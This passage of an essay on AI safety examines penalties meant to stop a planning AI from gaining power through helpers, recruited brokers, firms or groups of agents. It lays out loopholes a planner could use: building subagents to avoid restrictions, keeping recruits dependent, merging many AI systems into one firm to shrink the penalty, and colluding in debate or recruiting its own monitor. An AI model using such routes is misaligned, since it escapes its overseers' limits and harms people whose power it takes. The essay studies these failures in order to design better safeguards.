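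Power can also move from one person to another without anyone intending harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants to increase one user's control over a grid world shared with a bystander. They measured control by how much a person's actions affect what happens later, which differs from counting goals. Depending on the setup, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the environments. The researchers compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving everyone else with fewer. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the results depended heavily on what the designers told them to maximize.

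Recruitment can do the same, for example when a planner hires every broker in the city. A measure of human power would register the supplier's loss, but a penalty on the planner's own power might barely change.

| What the planner does | Recipient's power | Other people's power | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches a student chemistry | Rises | Usually unchanged | Benefit |
| Offers a courier ordinary work | Rises slightly | Unchanged | Neither |
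| Hires every broker in the city | Rises | Supplier's falls | Cost |
| Ties a guard to a contract he can't leave | Falls | Unchanged | Cost |
| Converts a manager to its goal | Unchanged | Unchanged | Cost, but the measure misses it |

The offer to the courier should be neither penalized nor credited. If paying people earned credit, a planner could pay twenty brokers generously to offset the penalty for a bribe. Real benefits, such as teaching, could already count in the planner's task without also reducing its penalties. A safer rule would penalize losses of human power and give no credit for gains. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar option, requiring that total human power never fall, but warn that sometimes no plan might satisfy it.

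The last row shows a more basic limitation. The measure counts what a person could achieve under any goal they might have, so it doesn't change when their actual goal does. After months of persuasion, the warehouse manager no longer wants to quit, move away or see her friends, though she could do so as easily as before. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating people's real goals because these change and are hard to identify, but without such estimates they can't detect a planner that changes people's goals.

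They also haven't studied how much power people have over other people's power. This matters for recruitment because some of the most useful recruits can direct others. In their discussion of sharing resources, they suggest that power may rise in proportion to money when people can pay others to make choices in their favor. If so, giving someone money gives them the power to recruit, and the planner may not need to recruit anyone else itself.

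### Removing the reason to use a helper

Alex Mennen commented to Armstrong that removing the incentive for subagents would be easier than forbidding them, and the point applies to all these measures. Without an incentive, the planner has no reason to look for helpers that a ban fails to cover.

In the grid world, the planner builds a helper because it would incur a penalty for walking past the red button and the helper doesn't. If the designers instead penalized pressing the red button, whoever pressed it, the planner could walk down the short corridor itself without a penalty and would have no reason to spend time building a helper. But this change would also remove the limit on the planner's own power, so in the version with teleporters, the planner could walk onto a teleporter itself.

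Mennen's approach works only for helpers that the planner uses to avoid a restriction. In the contract example, hiring twenty brokers scores 90 points and working alone scores 50 because the brokers negotiate better, which would still be true under a penalty that treated everyone alike. But such a penalty could make the planner account for the risk of hiring them. Suppose the penalty for a bribe is 10,000 points whoever offers it, and the planner would never offer one working alone. If there is a 0.1% chance that one of the brokers will offer a bribe, hiring them still scores 80. At 0.5% it scores 40, so the planner works alone.

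## When does organizing existing agents create a new one?

An agent-creation penalty might treat twenty brokers differently depending on whether they work separately or belong to a firm, whereas a penalty on bribes would not. Hiring twenty separate brokers gives an N of 0. But if the planner organizes the same twenty into a brokerage, the brokerage, which exists only under the plan, may also be an agent. The penalty might therefore already cover this form of recruitment.

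The answer depends on whether a group can be an agent in addition to its members. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that some groups can. He defines an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Economists explain a firm's behavior by treating it as a single profit-seeker, and some theories of international relations treat states similarly. List thinks that if our best explanations of a group have to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one.

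### A firm can disagree with its partners

Suppose three partners run the brokerage and agree that it should sign a deal only if the supplier is reliable (P) and the price is fair (Q).

| Partner | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's views are consistent, but a firm that adopted all three majority views would believe that the supplier is reliable and that the price is fair, while denying that both are true. To act consistently, it needs some other rule. If the partners vote on reliability and price and let those votes decide, the firm signs, although two of the three partners think it shouldn't. If they vote only on whether to sign, the firm refuses, although a majority accepts each reason for signing.

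In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Philip Pettit conclude from cases like this that a rational group's judgment on one question can't generally depend only on what its members think about that question. It has to depend on what they think about many questions together. Under the first rule, for example, if Ben and Cora each rejected both P and Q, one partner in three would still favor signing, but the firm would refuse instead of signing. The firm's view still comes entirely from its members' views, but it isn't a count of their votes on the deal.

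This is a good reason to list the brokerage separately from the people in it. It also shows how easily a planner could redirect an existing firm. If the planner persuades Ben that the supplier is unreliable, P fails two votes to one and the firm refuses the deal. N is 0 because the firm and all three partners exist anyway.

### Would the group change course?

The causal test can apply to groups too. Kenton and colleagues give a firm that sets its own prices as an example of an agent, and a firm is a group of people. But they don't explain in general when several agents make up a larger one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the test to cover this.

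Jørgensen and colleagues compare two models of the same group, one in which every member makes decisions and one in which a single decision-maker with a single goal replaces them all. The researcher then changes something, such as how much customers will pay, and checks whether the simpler model still predicts what the group does. If it does for every relevant change, the group counts as an agent. They also require that the group's behavior differ between at least two situations, because otherwise anything could count as an agent that has no preference about what happens.

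They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't adapt if none of its members do. Twenty delivery robots with frozen programs would not become an agent just by working in the same warehouse.

Sharing a goal isn't enough either. In a version of one of their examples, two brokers share a bonus, and each can settle early or hold out. The bonus is 1 if both settle, 2 if both hold out, and 0 if they do different things. If both are settling, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay at 1 indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would always get 2. The brokers therefore don't count as one agent unless each chooses expecting the other to adapt, in which case they always reach 2. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would count them as one agent either way, so the designers' choice between two closely related tests could change N.

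How a group makes decisions also affects how well it can be modeled as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. With median voting, their errors were 88.6% smaller than if they had assumed that nothing changed. With a scheme that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, the errors were 95.0% smaller. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9.3% larger.

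The citizens were the same each time, so the difference came from the voting rule. Some of the last result probably reflects the random draw, which makes any prediction harder. The simulation is a simple proof of concept, but it suggests that a planner could change N by rewriting a group's rules, without adding or removing members.

### Four ways to use twenty brokers

Suppose the planner has four ways to get the same twenty brokers to negotiate its contract. It can found a brokerage and employ them, buy the brokerage where they already work, become a client of that brokerage, or contact them separately as freelancers who never meet. Suppose also that each plan is worth 90 points before the penalty, which is still 60 points per new agent.

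| Plan | New agents (N) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Found a brokerage | 1 | 30 |
| Buy the brokerage | 0 | 90 |
| Hire the brokerage | 0 | 90 |
| Link separate freelancers | Probably 0 | 90 |

Founding a company now scores less than the 50 for working alone, so the planner won't found one. But the planner still has no reason to work alone, because the other three plans put the same people to the same work without a penalty. The penalty would still be 60 points if the new company had 10,000 people, so even where it applies, it hardly reflects how much the planner has organized.

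Buying a company can sometimes count as creating an agent. A company that exists only on a register has no beliefs or goals, and it would not change course if the market changed. If the planner buys such a company and staffs it, the resulting agent exists only because of the plan, so N is 1 under the causal test. Designers who counted registered companies instead would get 0. The planner could also buy a working brokerage and replace its partners, rules and purpose. That is close to founding a new one, and the designers would have to decide how much change makes a new agent, as they did for the warehouse manager.

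The freelancers are the most difficult case. Suppose each of the twenty handles one part of the negotiation and reports only to the planner. If the supplier starts to care more about fast delivery than price, the planner sends new instructions and all the freelancers change what they do. The group adapts only because the planner does, although from the outside it looks like a unit that adapts. Without new instructions, each freelancer would carry on with the old task.

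If the designers draw the boundary around only the freelancers, there is no new agent. If they include the planner, there is certainly an agent inside the boundary, but it could be either a new organization or the same planner with more workers. If it is the same planner, N stays at 0, because the planner also exists under the null action.

The planner could also give the freelancers a shared message board and a rule for dividing the bonus, and then leave. If the freelancers kept adapting together, they would have become something like a firm, and N would be 1. So this penalty gives the planner a reason to keep its recruits dependent on it, whereas penalties on control and on the planner's own power gave it a reason to make them independent.

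If someone switches the planner off, twenty freelancers waiting for its instructions are much less likely to keep working than a company with its own managers. However, the freelancers can do just as much damage while the planner is running.

### Counting the members as well

A new brokerage might have four departments, each of which adapts as a unit. If designers counted the departments as well as the firm, N would be 5 and the penalty would be 300 points. The planner could get the penalty back to 60 by abolishing the departments, with little effect on what the firm could do.

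The opposite approach is to count only the largest agent and treat every agent inside it as a part. This avoids counting the same activity twice, but it creates a loophole. If the planner builds twenty automated negotiators and runs them separately, N is 20 and the penalty is 1,200 points, but organizing them into a single firm reduces N to 1 and the penalty to 60. The planner could then launch any number of new AI systems and be penalized for only one, provided they worked together closely enough.

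This rule would be even worse if designers compared the total number of agents with and without the plan. Founding the human brokerage would then remove twenty agents from the list and add one, so N would be −19. The plan's score would rise from 30 to 1,230, giving the planner a strong incentive to absorb people into organizations.

Counting both levels is safer, since new negotiators would then add to N wherever they worked. But designers would still have to decide how many levels there are. *A phylogeny of agents*, an essay on different ways of describing agents, considers a fully automated firm made up of many AI systems. An observer could describe the firm as a market, as a system that makes predictions, or as a single maximizer. The first description suggests many agents, and the third suggests one. The essay adds that the firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under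 another.

Even very small systems raise this problem. In a common reinforcement learning design, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor favors actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is optimized only for accuracy, so neither aims directly at the reward. Kenton and colleagues find two agents if they model both components in full, and one reward-seeking agent if they leave out the details. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the second description is a valid summary of the first. They count this as a success because it explains how the system can pursue a goal that neither component has, but it also means that 1 and 2 are both correct values of N.

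### Is every team an agent?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, studies agents made of other agents, such as companies with departments or states with citizens. He wants a mathematical theory that describes the whole and its parts in the same terms, while allowing them to have different beliefs and goals, including goals about each other. For example, a company might want its employees to be more loyal. He says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory way to distinguish a real "superagent" from several agents that happen to be together. In practice, he asks whether treating the group as an agent helps predict its behavior.

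This standard is reasonable for research, but a penalty needs a definite number. One reader of Kulveit's post suggested a spectrum on which mobs, companies and countries are somewhat less agent-like than a person. The same reader added that groups form and dissolve all the time, which most mathematical models of interaction ignore. If every team counted as a new agent, a planner that arranged a meeting or a football game would incur the same 60 points as one that founded a private army. The hobby club that builds engines for a planner would count too, along with every other club.

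List's account avoids the worst of this. He doesn't think that pedestrians who happen to be on the same street form an agent, because we gain nothing by explaining them that way. He says the same of workers on strike and of villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They may share an intention and achieve something together, but the individuals are still the ones who act, and a group agent needs more organization than that.

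So the penalty wouldn't have to apply to every team. But the exceptions create a problem, because a planner could organize a riot or a strike of 10,000 people without adding to N. List drew his distinction to identify which groups can bear responsibility and hold rights. A penalty based on it would exempt a large crowd that acts together once, but not a three-person firm that meets regularly. The firm may last longer and adapt better, so the distinction isn't quite arbitrary, but it is a poor guide to which group could do more harm.

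### AI systems with a shared channel

AI systems can become a group without anyone founding one. Suppose a planner rents three systems that are already running. One finds weaknesses in software, another writes code and the third has an account on a company's network. None of them could break into the network's protected files alone, but together they might if the planner gives them a shared memory.

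*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes dangerous capabilities that emerge in a group from dangerous goals that do. The causal test depends on goals, so if the three systems only carry out the planner's instructions, they have gained a capability but may not have formed a new agent, in which case N is 0. If they begin to pursue a project of their own through the shared memory, N could be 1, even if they are bad at it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about both, and notes that a combination of specialized agents could be dangerous even if none of them is capable enough to cause concern alone.

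Designers could test for a group goal by changing the task so that the three systems can succeed only if they all switch to a new approach. If they switch together when the channel is open but not when it is closed, that is some evidence that they adapt as a group. In the July 2026 attack, the agents divided work over a message board, but most joined for their own reasons, so they seem more like List's strikers than a firm.

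Copies of one model may become a group more easily than unrelated systems do. If the two brokers with the shared bonus were copies, each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice. Each would then compare only the outcomes in which both choose alike, worth 1 and 2, and so hold out. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a different idea of rational choice may be appropriate for copies, but leave the details for later work.

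It can also be hard to tell how many agents are using a channel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a single party posing as many independent agents to carry out a coordinated strategy. Twenty accounts that seem to be cooperating might therefore all belong to one agent.

A penalty on new groups would be most useful when the agents are supposed to be opponents. In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debate stops working if the two systems collude to pursue some other goal, because they have then in effect become one agent. A planner could similarly recruit the AI system that monitors it. Recruiting the monitor adds nothing to N by itself, but if the designers count the planner and the monitor together as a new agent, the penalty is 60 points, the same as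 for founding a brokerage.
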